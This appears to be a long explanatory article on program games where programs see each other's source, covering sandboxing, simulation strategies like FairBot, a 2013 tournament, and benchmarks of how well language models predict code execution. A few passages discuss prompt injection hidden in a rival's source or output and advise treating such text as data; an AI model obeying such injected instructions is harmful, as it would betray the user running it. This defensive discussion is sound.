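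A purpose-built virtual machine goes further, because its language can express only what the game needs. In Core War, programs written in an assembly-like language called Redcode fight inside a simulated memory. Redcode has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. The simulator also counts instructions and stops the match at a fixed number. This is fairer than a limit in seconds, because a program might finish in time on a fast computer but not on a slow one. Fortnow's rule of reducing the payoff for each step of computation would need such a count.

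WebAssembly engines and purpose-built machines usually run inside an ordinary process on the host, so a flaw in one can expose that process. Running them inside a restricted process or a small virtual machine is a sensible extra protection.

### Keeping hostile text away from the model

Even a perfect sandbox returns the program's output, so it can't protect a language model from what that output contains. The best protection is to show the model almost none of it. The code above reduces every run to "C", "D", "timeout" or "invalid" and discards error messages, so the rival can't use the output to send the model a written message.

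A model sometimes needs to see an error message, for example to find out whether the fault is in the player's own wrapper. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such work into stages so that no stage both sees untrusted text and has network access. They point out that a hijacked stage can still pass misleading text to the next one. A player can reduce this risk by having a separate model, with no tools or private data, read the message and choose from a fixed list of answers such as "fault in the wrapper" or "fault in the rival". This advice comes from general work on AI agents, not from experiments with program games.

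The source code can also contain instructions aimed at the model. Deleting comments and documentation removes some of them, but others can remain in strings and variable names. The prompt should therefore tell the model to treat everything in the source as material to analyze.

### A checklist for a tournament organizer

1. Keep the engine, the scores and the other entries outside the sandbox. Send in the opponent's source and the history, and accept only a move in return.
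2. Start a new sandbox for every match and delete it afterwards. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) mentions a system in which missing barriers between files let data leak from one session to another.
3. Run each entry without administrator rights or network access, and limit its files, memory, processes and time. If a restriction fails to take effect, don't run the entry. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which judges programs that language models write, stops immediately if it can't give up its administrator rights.
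4. Publish the limits and say what happens when a program exceeds them. Count steps instead of seconds if the language allows it.
5. Provide a function that simulates the opponent in a sandbox of its own and returns a move or "timeout". This lets authors simulate without risking disqualification, which they could not do in the Darwin Game.
6. Give programs exactly the source text that the engine will run, and provide a function that compares programs after parsing.
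7. Before the tournament, submit harmless test programs that try to read a forbidden file, contact a server, use too much memory and loop forever. *Agentic AI Security* describes a ready-made set of such tests called SandboxEval.
8. Play some matches with known results. Tit for Tat should cooperate only once against a program that always defects. With the engine error from the first Darwin Game run, it would have copied its own cooperation forever.
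9. Update the sandbox software, and keep every program, random seed and result so that a faulty run can be repeated.

### A checklist for an agent that receives code from a stranger

Many AI agents have no sandbox unless someone sets one up. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them without one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. As of July 2026, Claude Code included a sandbox that users had to switch on, while Aider and OpenClaw ran commands directly on the user's machine.

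1. Check that a sandbox is active before running anything. If there is none, only read the program.
2. Parse the source first and list its imports and any calls that run other code. Never load the program into the agent's own process.
3. Keep passwords, notes and unsubmitted strategies out of the sandbox. The rival needs only the source that the agent would submit anyway and a history of moves.
4. Switch off the network and set limits on time, memory, processes and output.
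5. Use a fresh process for each input, so that the program can't carry information from one test to the next.
6. Accept only valid moves, and don't read anything else the program prints.
7. Record a timeout or crash as an unknown result, because the program might still cooperate or defect on that input in the real match.

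## Running the rival on your own source in a one-shot game

In a one-shot game, a player who has the rival's program can usually learn its move with a single run, because the rival's only input is the player's own source. A language model that only reads the rival's code has to estimate that move. A player who runs the program also doesn't need to look for triggers. Suppose a rival cooperates unless the other program contains exactly 17 commas. The run ends in a defection if the player's own source has 17 commas, and otherwise the trigger has no effect on this game.

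A player can run the rival's program on their own source before submitting only if the rival's author has already submitted or published it. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) discusses this case with Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University. If the first player submits a program that runs the other program and copies its move, the second player does best by cooperating, which earns 3 instead of 1. If both players submit at the same time, only the programs receive each other's source, so any simulation has to happen inside them during the match.

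### What must not change between the test and the match

The test run predicts the rival's move in the match only if the match repeats the same computation. The rival has to be deterministic and finish within the time limit, the environment has to be the same both times, and neither program can change after the test.

If the rival draws random numbers, the player needs many runs to estimate how often the rival cooperates. If 300 runs produce no defection, the player can be about 95% confident that the rival defects less than 1% of the time. Some programs behave randomly even though their code doesn't look random. In Python, for example, the built-in hash of a string normally changes each time the interpreter starts, so a rival that bases its move on such a hash can cooperate in the test and defect in the match.

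If the rival doesn't finish within the player's own time limit, its move remains unknown, because the tournament may let it run longer. A program's move can also depend on the computer's speed. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the resulting move, but defects if the opponent hasn't finished by then. BudgetBot could therefore cooperate on a fast computer and defect against the same opponent on a slow one.

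Even small differences between the test environment and the real match can change how a program behaves. In a 2013 tournament for programs written in Scheme, one entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used the `eval` function, probably because `eval` works differently in an interactive session and in a finished program. A player should test with the organizer's own software, in a sandbox that looks to the rival like the real match, because some rivals check whether they are being simulated.

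Finally, the tested programs have to be the ones that play. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other side might share fake source code or change the program after sharing it. An organizer can prevent both by publishing a cryptographic hash of each submission, a short string of characters that changes if the text does.

The exact text of the player's own program matters just as much, since adding a single space after the test is enough to make CliqueBot defect. Testing the rival on a simpler stand-in for the player's program can also mislead. The same forum post gives a program that cooperates with opponents that ignore their input and defects against most others, so it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator in the test and then probably defect against the player's real program.

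### Drafting and testing a program

A language model can test each draft of its own program against the rival. In the code below, `run` starts a program in a sandbox, passes it the other program's source and returns "C", "D", "timeout" or "invalid".

```python
PAYOFF = {("C", "C"): 3, ("C", "D"): 0, ("D", "C"): 5, ("D", "D"): 1}

def test_draft(draft, rival):          # both are source texts
    rival_move = run(rival, draft)     # the rival, given the draft
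    my_move = run(draft, rival)        # the draft, given the rival
    return PAYOFF.get((my_move, rival_move), "unknown")
```

1. Read the rival's program and note what in the other player's source could change its move.
2. Write a complete draft and save it to a file.
3. Run the rival on the draft and the draft on the rival, and compute the payoff.
4. If the payoff is unknown or looks too low, revise the draft and repeat both runs, even if only a comment has changed.
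5. Submit the saved file with the best payoff, and check that its hash matches the tested version.

The draft needs its own test run because it may not do what its author intended. In 2013, one entrant submitted a draft even after noticing that it defected against itself and cooperated with a program that always defects.

A model can get a first impression of the rival by running it on two very short drafts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table shows what four simple rivals would do.

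| Rival | Its move against "always cooperate" | Its move against "always defect" | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C | C | 5, by defecting |
| Always defects | D | D | 1, by defecting |
| Runs the other program and copies its move | C | D | 3, by cooperating |
| CliqueBot | D | D | 3, by submitting CliqueBot's exact text |

CliqueBot and the unconditional defector give identical results here, and would for almost any draft a model might try. Running the rival only tests a draft, so the model has to read CliqueBot's source to find the one text that earns 3.

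Reading the rival's program can also suggest a draft that exploits it. Filan took part in a tournament of short JavaScript programs in which many entries cooperated if they found a string announcing cooperation in their opponent's source. A model that reads such a rival could put the string in a comment and defect. Running the rival once on this draft would show whether it earns 5.

### Programs that simulate each other

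When both players submit at the same time, a program can run the rival during the match. The simplest version copies whatever the rival does:

```python
def copier(other_source):
    return run(other_source, MY_SOURCE)
```

`MY_SOURCE` is the program's own text, which it can reproduce with a standard technique called a quine. The copier works against many rivals, but two copiers simulate each other endlessly, so both time out.

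Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with one extra line. The program, called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the simulated move:

```python
def fairbot(other_source):
    if random.random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return run(other_source, MY_SOURCE)
```

Two FairBots always cooperate with each other. Eventually one run in the chain of simulations returns C without starting another, and every run above it copies that C. Unlike CliqueBots, they still cooperate when their code differs in spacing, variable names or the value of ε. They also cooperate with some programs that search for a proof that their rival cooperates.

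Oesterheld compares FairBot to Tit for Tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to Tit for Tat's first round, and copying the simulated move corresponds to the later rounds. The same construction turns any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game. A LessWrong user called solipsist had described a program much like FairBot in 2013, called MimicBot.

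With ε = 0.05, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains 1/ε = 20 runs on average. The tournament starts the first run, and the other 19 are simulations. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a match between two such FairBots takes 40 runs on average.

A time limit has to allow for chains much longer than the average. About 36% of chains have more than 20 runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and about 1% have more than 90. If the tournament counts an unfinished simulation as a defection, every run above it copies the defection, so a limit of 20 runs would turn more than a third of FairBot's moves into defections.

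Filan and Oesterheld discuss a shortcut for a program that recognizes its rival as another FairBot. Instead of running the chain, the program can draw the chain's length at random and work out the result directly. For two FairBots the result is C at any length, so the program can simply cooperate. This works only for rivals that the program recognizes, so it still needs the general method for all the others.

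### How large ε can be

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes FairBot easier to exploit. A rival that always defects gets 5 when FairBot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a rival that defects only some of the time can do better, which lowers the limit on ε to 1/3.

To see why, suppose the rival cooperates with probability *q*. FairBot then cooperates with probability *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The two moves in the match are independent, because the move that FairBot copies comes from a separate run with new random numbers. The rival's average payoff is

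3*qx* + 5(1 − *q*)*x* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x* − *q* − *qx*.

Substituting for *x* gives

*u*(*q*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

Always cooperating gives *u*(1) = 3. The slope of *u* is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)*q*, which falls as *q* rises and reaches 1 − 3ε at *q* = 1. If ε is at most 1/3, the slope is never negative, so the rival does best by always cooperating. If ε is larger, the slope is negative near *q* = 1, and the rival gains by sometimes defecting. With ε = 0.4, for example, cooperating with probability 5/6 earns about 3.02.

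This covers every program that the other player could submit, however complicated, provided that it halts and cannot detect whether it is in a simulation. Any such program has a fixed probability of cooperating with this FairBot, and the formula depends only on that probability. But a program that detects simulation can cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and earn 5.

The table shows the tradeoff for a few values of ε.

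| ε | Average runs per chain | Chains with more than 20 runs | Payoff to a rival that always defects | FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 82% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 36% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.03% | 2.33 | 0.67 |

A value near 0.2 seems sensible when time is short. Cooperation is still stable, only about one chain in a hundred has more than 20 runs, and FairBot loses only 0.2 points to an unconditional defector.

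### Three or more players

With three players, a FairBot that simulates both opponents starts two new runs whenever it doesn't cooperate outright. Each run therefore starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, or 1.9 with ε = 0.05. The number of simulations tends to grow, and the program has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

Simulating one opponent at random keeps the chain of simulations short, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this can't sustain cooperation. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by moving 3 points from one to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, because player 2 may be exploiting the others or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection in the chain.

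Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which give them lower counts. The count limits the depth of every branch, so the simulations always end.

The number of simulations still grows so fast with depth that the average running time is infinite when ε is small. But most simulations are duplicates, since with *n* players there are only *n* different ones at each depth. A program can avoid repeating them by storing its results. With three players and ε = 0.05, it needs about 57 simulations on average (three at each of 19 depths).

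Cooper and colleagues proved that, with shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to as punishment. Without shared random numbers, no program based on simulation can always do this. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

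Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and the other two programs each simulate it and hire a lawyer if it defects. The two simulations use separate random numbers, so each produces a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other. Both programs hire lawyers only 9 times in 16, and the defector averages 10.75, more than it would get by cooperating. Giving both programs the same random numbers solves this, because their simulations then produce the same moves. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) does something similar by having the players run one joint simulation instead of separate ones.

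### When each simulation has a price

So far, simulations have only taken time. If each one also lowers the player's payoff even slightly, two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. Either player could switch to a program that always cooperates. The other FairBot would still cooperate with it, so the player would get the same 3 without the deduction for 19 simulations. But if players stop checking, defection becomes profitable again.

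Kovařík and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem, in which only one player can simulate the other, for a fee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that player would defect whatever the simulation showed, so the information would be worthless. The researchers therefore used a trust game. Alice can invest $100,000 through a company's AI system or walk away. If she invests and the system cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. For $7,000, she can first run the system to see what it will do.

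In the equilibrium where she uses this option, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise invests blindly. The company's system defects 7% of the time. These numbers make each side indifferent between its choices:

- The company makes $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it makes $150,000 when Alice invests blindly and nothing when she simulates. The two are equal if she invests blindly one time in six.
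- A simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the system would have defected. At a defection rate of 7%, this is worth $7,000 on average, exactly what she pays.

Alice makes $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, whereas both get nothing if she walks away. But in another equilibrium, the system usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

Lowering the price of a simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000, she would still run one five times in six, but the system would defect only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, a simulation would no longer be worth its cost.

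Simulation that takes little compute helps both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, but it can hurt both players in other games. In another of their examples, two partners could start a business, and one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business.

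These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact move, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines simulations that reveal only the probabilities. In a similar game, Alice gains $20,000 if the robot she is dealing with cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so she breaks even if it cooperates five times in six. The robot's owner has no reason to make it cooperate more often than that. Alice therefore can't earn enough to cover the cost of simulating, and she walks away, as she would if she couldn't simulate.

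Giving Alice the option of a partial investment, with less to gain and much less to lose, can restore some trust. The owner then has to make the robot cooperate about 88% of the time, because at any lower rate Alice would switch to the smaller investment. An organizer who wants simulation to support cooperation can more simply supply every program's random numbers as an input that others can reproduce.

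### The 2013 tournament and its MimicBots

Alex Mennen ran the 2013 tournament on LessWrong, in which 21 programs each played one round against every other program. Each program received its opponent's source and had 10 seconds to return a move. If it crashed or ran out of time, it got the payoff for cooperating and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by making either program hang.

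Before the deadline, a user called So8res urged others to submit "rank-*N* MimicBots", which avoid endless simulation by lowering the rank at each step. A rank 0 MimicBot always cooperates. A MimicBot of any higher rank runs its opponent against the MimicBot one rank below and copies the opponent's move. Rank 1 therefore cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, and Mennen had given such a program as a sample entry.

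A MimicBot of any rank can be exploited. For example, a rank 10 MimicBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with rank 9, even one that defects against rank 10. An exploiter can therefore pick a target rank, cooperate with the ranks below it, and defect against the target and every rank above it. With the payoffs used here, it gets 5 from the target rank, 3 from lower ranks and 1 from higher ranks, which defect because the exploiter defects in their simulations. Compared with always cooperating, it gains 2 points if its target matches the opponent's rank and loses 2 if its target is too low.

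So8res suggested drawing the rank at random from 3 to 1,002. An exploiter could safely aim at the highest rank, but it would gain only once in 1,000 matches. Reading the rank in the source is of limited help, because the exploiter receives the text of rank *N* in the match and of rank *N* − 1 in the simulation, and the number alone doesn't show which is which. FairBot's text contains no rank for an exploiter to aim at.

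A player called BloodyShrimp found another weakness in rank-*N* MimicBots, which have to write modified copies of themselves. A copy can differ in length from the version its author typed. BloodyShrimp assumed that the length would usually change only once, and wrote a program that recorded the length of an opponent's source and defected if that length changed.

MimicBots of rank 1 and above also cooperate with unconditional cooperators, as FairBot does, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. One reason to accept this, which Oesterheld gives in the interview with Filan, is that a clever opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with it, and so on up the ranks. A program that defected against the unconditional cooperator would then lose the cooperation of the higher-ranked ones. But Oesterheld doubts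 that many tournament entrants would randomize like this, and recommends exploiting simple cooperators there.

Random players took the top three places in the official results. Another forum member later ran the tournament 100 more times and averaged the scores. The table shows six of the 21 programs.

| Author | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with three unconditional cooperators; waited 9 seconds and defected against the rest |
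| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated its opponents; defected in every official match |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Low-rank MimicBot with the length check |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Defected at random half the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Defected at random half the time |

The reruns show that luck decided the official result. Three entries were identical unconditional cooperators, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28 in the official run. Their averages over the reruns were within 0.06 points of each other.

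Random programs also exposed a weakness of simulation. A simulator that runs a coin-flipping opponent once gets a misleading answer half the time. Running it five times reveals the randomness in about 94% of cases, but only in about 67% if the opponent defects 80% of the time, as Sy's program does. Defecting is the best reply to both, since their moves don't depend on the source they receive.

Quinn's program won with the help of a 9-second wait meant to trap simulators, not by simulating well. An opponent that ran the program twice would exceed the 10-second limit and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn got 1 either way, so the wait helped only by lowering other players' scores, which makes sense when only the top scorer wins a prize. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* argues that the most principled approach is to reward players in proportion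 to the points they earn, which would have made the wait pointless.

The success of selbram's program is also weak evidence for simulation. The program was a MimicBot that also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own source properly. It found far fewer MimicBots to cooperate with than selbram had expected, and it behaved like an unconditional defector. Another player checked every program that had cooperated with it and found that, apart from Sy's random program, all but one would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. Simulation therefore gained it about one extra cooperator in 20 matches.

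The reruns used the same 21 programs, so they can't show how simulators would do in a different field. A rough calculation suggests that a small change in the field could be enough to make a simulator score better than a program that always defects. It assumes 20 opponents, of which three always cooperate and the rest are either defectors or FairBots with ε = 0.05. If three of the opponents are FairBots, a player scores 32.6 by always defecting and 31.3 by submitting another FairBot. If four are FairBots, always defecting scores 32.8 and submitting another FairBot scores 33.35.

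## How much execution adds to a model's accuracy

When a single run settles a rival's move, its advantage over reading is the share of cases in which the model would have predicted the wrong move. Researchers have often measured this share for ordinary software, but people use "execution feedback" for three different things:

- running the program on the very input in question, which replaces the model's prediction with a fact
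- showing the model runs on other inputs, from which it has to infer what happens on a new one
- training a model on records of running programs, so that it predicts better when it can't run anything

Running the program on the input itself rules out a wrong answer. Showing other runs and training on traces only make one less likely.

### Predicting outputs without running anything

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how well models predict what code does. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each simple enough that a good programmer could work through it in a minute or so. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step. One function it got wrong removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because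 the string ends in e and so the first step removes nothing.

Models have since nearly solved this test. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) reported 94.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harder test, with 400 cases made from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. In each case, a model had to predict the program's output on two inputs, one giving a shorter run and one a longer run. It also had to predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. The models could not run code or use any other tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

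| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
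| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As in SPARC, reasoning before answering made a very large difference. Longer runs of the same source code were harder. In one case, a loop repeated 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. On the Python programs, the four models with high reasoning went from right to wrong 339 times when given the longer input instead of the shorter one, and from wrong to right only 26 times. The longer runs also produced larger numbers and sometimes followed different branches, so length may not be the only cause.

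For some code, these models answered almost no questions correctly. On a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 questions right and every other model got none right.

A ten-round match with a simple strategy is closer to the shorter runs, and a match of several hundred rounds is closer to the longer ones. Running the program would have added 7 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the shorter runs and 23 on the longer ones. The gap is probably smaller for newer models.

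Even a small error rate matters when a player needs many predictions. If a model is right about each move 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten moves of a match right less than half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A model with 99.9% accuracy would still misjudge about one of the 1,023 possible histories of a ten-round game, and the player wouldn't know which one.

### Where a model's tracing goes wrong

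Models that mispredict a program's output have often understood the code. *CodeReasoner* (2025) examined 50 failures by small models and found that 47 happened while the model was tracing the execution, not while it was working out what the code was for. One model explained a function correctly, then acted as if the word "biec" contained an "a". Running the program fixes this kind of mistake.

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in more detail in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They gave four reasoning models 427 short Python programs with twelve inputs each: five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs that should cause an error. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. Adding up their counts gives an error rate of 5.9% on the regular inputs and 10.8%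 on the edge cases.

This is a reason for caution when judging a rival's program by reading it, because a hidden defection is most likely to occur on unusual inputs. But an ordinary-looking history can also trigger a defection.

The researchers sorted the failures on regular and edge inputs into nine types. The counts below add up all four models.

| Type of error | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
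| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Going through a loop that should never start |
| Misreporting the output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 113 | Leaving out an update inside a loop |
| Failing to check a fact | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Getting the length of a string wrong |
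| Control flow | 89 | Treating two different characters as equal in a condition |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | Giving the wrong value for a hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Making up large numbers instead of calculating them |

Almost half of the failures were computation errors, so an author who hides a trigger pattern behind long arithmetic is relying on the type of step that models get wrong most often.

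Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a tool could help with these errors. For each of 439 failures caused by a computation error, they wrote and ran a line of Python for the step the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the computed value, and asked it to finish. The number of wrong answers fell from 439 to 181.

This shows the limits of running only part of a program. The models sometimes ignored the correct value, made another mistake further on, or introduced a new one. Running the whole program would have given the right output in every case, so a player who can run a rival should run all of it and not just use Python as a calculator while tracing the code by hand. The result doesn't show how well a model uses tools on its own, because the researchers found the faulty step and wrote the code for it.

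It is also hard to predict which programs a model will misjudge. In this study, the programs that models misjudged had fewer branches on average than those they got right. Chen and colleagues also found no consistent link between the number of branches and the error rate, so a rival's program is worth running even if it looks simple.

### Finding an input that makes something happen

So far, the model has had to predict the result of a given input. Someone looking for a hidden defection knows what result to look for and needs to find an input that produces it.

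In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks on the same programs. Their benchmark has 445 pairs of questions. In one question of each pair, the model has to say exactly which lines of a program will run on a given input. In the other, it has to change that input so that the program reaches a branch it didn't reach before. The researchers checked the new input by running the program on it.

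On simpler programs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was about as good at predicting which lines would run as at finding an input that reaches a given branch. On the most complex set, it predicted the lines correctly 59.6% of the time but found a working input 91.5% of the time. GPT-5 Mini scored 36.2% and 83.0% on that set. Finding an input is easier partly because many inputs can reach a branch, but only one list of lines is correct. Still, a model can often find such an input without being able to trace everything the program does on the way.

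For the trigger program, the corresponding tasks are to predict its move after DCCDDCDC and to find a history that makes it defect after the other player cooperated. A model that suggests such a history doesn't need to be reliable, because running the program once shows whether the history works, and the model can try several times. With five attempts instead of one, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on the most complex programs rose from 83.0% to 95.7%.

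GPT-5 Mini also did better when it could write an input from scratch instead of changing an existing one. With a single attempt, its success rate on the medium set rose from 77% to 93%. A player looking for a trigger would therefore probably do better to ask for a complete history than for a change to an ordinary match.

But this benchmark specifies the branch to reach. A model can't aim for a branch it has overlooked, and a rival's author may have written a condition easy to see but hard to satisfy. The default target was the branch that would make the most new lines run, whereas a trigger may lead to only one new line. When the researchers instead chose the branches that added the fewest lines, GPT-5 Mini did worse on the two simpler sets and better on the most complex one.

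### Showing a model runs on other inputs

A player often has records of a rival's earlier matches, or can easily make some. The model can use these records to predict what the rival will do next, but it still has to generalize from them.

*TestWeaver* (Le, Van and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to help a model write tests for ordinary Python software. When no existing test reaches a certain line, the system first cuts the program down to the statements that affect that line. If the model still can't write a test that reaches it, the system runs an existing test that comes close, writes the variables' values next to the code as comments, and asks the model to try again.

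On 35 Python projects, the tests covered 68% of lines and 62% of branches. CoverUp, an earlier system that mostly repeats its request without such guidance, covered 61% and 47%. Some of this gain came from shortening the code rather than from showing runs to the model. In one example, GPT-4o reached the target line in 9 of 100 attempts with the full program and in all 100 with the shortened one. Removing any one of the three parts (the shortened code, the nearby test or the recorded values) lowered coverage by up to 12%.

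Recorded values could be especially useful against a disguised trigger. Suppose the author of the trigger program had replaced the stored pattern with a long calculation. Running it on almost any history and recording the variables would give something like this:

```python
pattern = decode(SECRET)       # pattern = "DCCDDCDC"
if pattern in other_moves:     # other_moves = "CCDC", condition is False
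    return "D"
```

The program cooperates in this run, but the recorded values show the pattern. The model doesn't have to do the arithmetic and can test the history DCCDDCDC directly in the next run.

An author can prevent this by storing a hash of the pattern and comparing it with a hash of the other player's last eight moves. The recorded values would then contain only two hashes that don't match. A player could still find an eight-move pattern by trying them all, but there are too many forty-move patterns to try.

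Recorded values can also carry a prompt injection, so a player should pass on only numbers and strings made up of C and D.

Without the values, a set of ordinary matches can mislead. The trigger program cooperates throughout a match with Tit for Tat, and a hundred such matches would make a model more confident that the program is harmless. Extra runs help if they differ in ways that change what the code does.

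### Training a model on execution traces

Most models learn about code mainly from its text. The FAIR CodeGen Team also trained its Code World Model (CWM) on what happens when code runs. The team recorded the execution of more than 120 million Python functions, noting each line as it ran and the values of the local variables before and after. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that the model learns to predict the next line to run and the resulting state, so it simulates the program.

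To measure the effect, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions of the model on different mixtures of data. The table compares two that differ only in whether the mixture included traces.

| Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a CRUXEval function's output | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| Finding an input that gives a certain output | 45.8% | 51.5% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 18.6% | 18.4% |

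The traces show how a program gets from an input to its output, and they greatly improved the ability to follow those steps. They helped much less with finding an input, which a player must do to find a trigger, and not at all with fixing bugs. A good score at predicting outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model will be good at finding a rival's hidden behavior.

On CRUXEval, the full-size model was 87.7% accurate when it wrote out a trace line by line and 94.3% accurate when it reasoned in ordinary language, but the traces averaged 497 tokens and the ordinary reasoning 1,164. A player can also compare each line of a trace with a real run to see where the model first went wrong.

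The team planned to develop this into a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead to later lines or predict which inputs lead to a given state. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) takes up this idea. Such a tool would be most useful when a player has the source but can't run it, for example because a module is missing or there is no safe sandbox. A player who can run the program gains little from a predicted result.

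An exception is whether a program ever stops. Reasoning can help here because a run that exceeds its time limit doesn't show whether the program would have finished later. *CWM* includes a test with 230 small programs, half of which never stop on some input. With reasoning, CWM answered about 94% correctly, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. Real software is much larger than these programs, and in a tournament with a time limit, whether the rival finishes in time matters more than whether it would ever finish.

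### CodeClash: models that can test but often don't

All the gains so far come from tests on ordinary functions, contest solutions and software libraries. There is much less evidence on rival programs. Hennes and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiments gave mixed results for testing and revising programs.

*CodeClash* is the largest experiment in which models with shell access write competing programs. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments across six games, usually with 15 rounds each. Before each round, a model had up to 30 turns to study the logs of earlier rounds, run tests and change its code. The programs then played each other, usually hundreds or thousands of times per round.

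Normally, a model couldn't see its opponent's code. In a variant of Core War with three of the models, each received its opponent's code from the previous round. The table shows how this changed the share of rounds each model won.

| Model | Rounds won with access to the code | Change from the normal game | Rounds in which it opened the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
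| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

The model that looked at the code least often gained the most, but this doesn't show that looking is harmful. Both players gained access at the same time, so a change in one model's results may be due to what its opponent did. Each model also played only about 300 rounds, so chance alone could produce a change of about 7 points even if the rounds were independent, and rounds in the same tournament are not. The safest conclusion is that access to the code made no large difference for these models.

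This variant measures the effect of being able to read a rival's previous program, not the effect of running it. Unlike in a program game, the programs also didn't receive each other's source as input.

The more useful finding concerns how the models used the feedback they had. GPT-5 judged the models' work in each round, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones on 100 examples.

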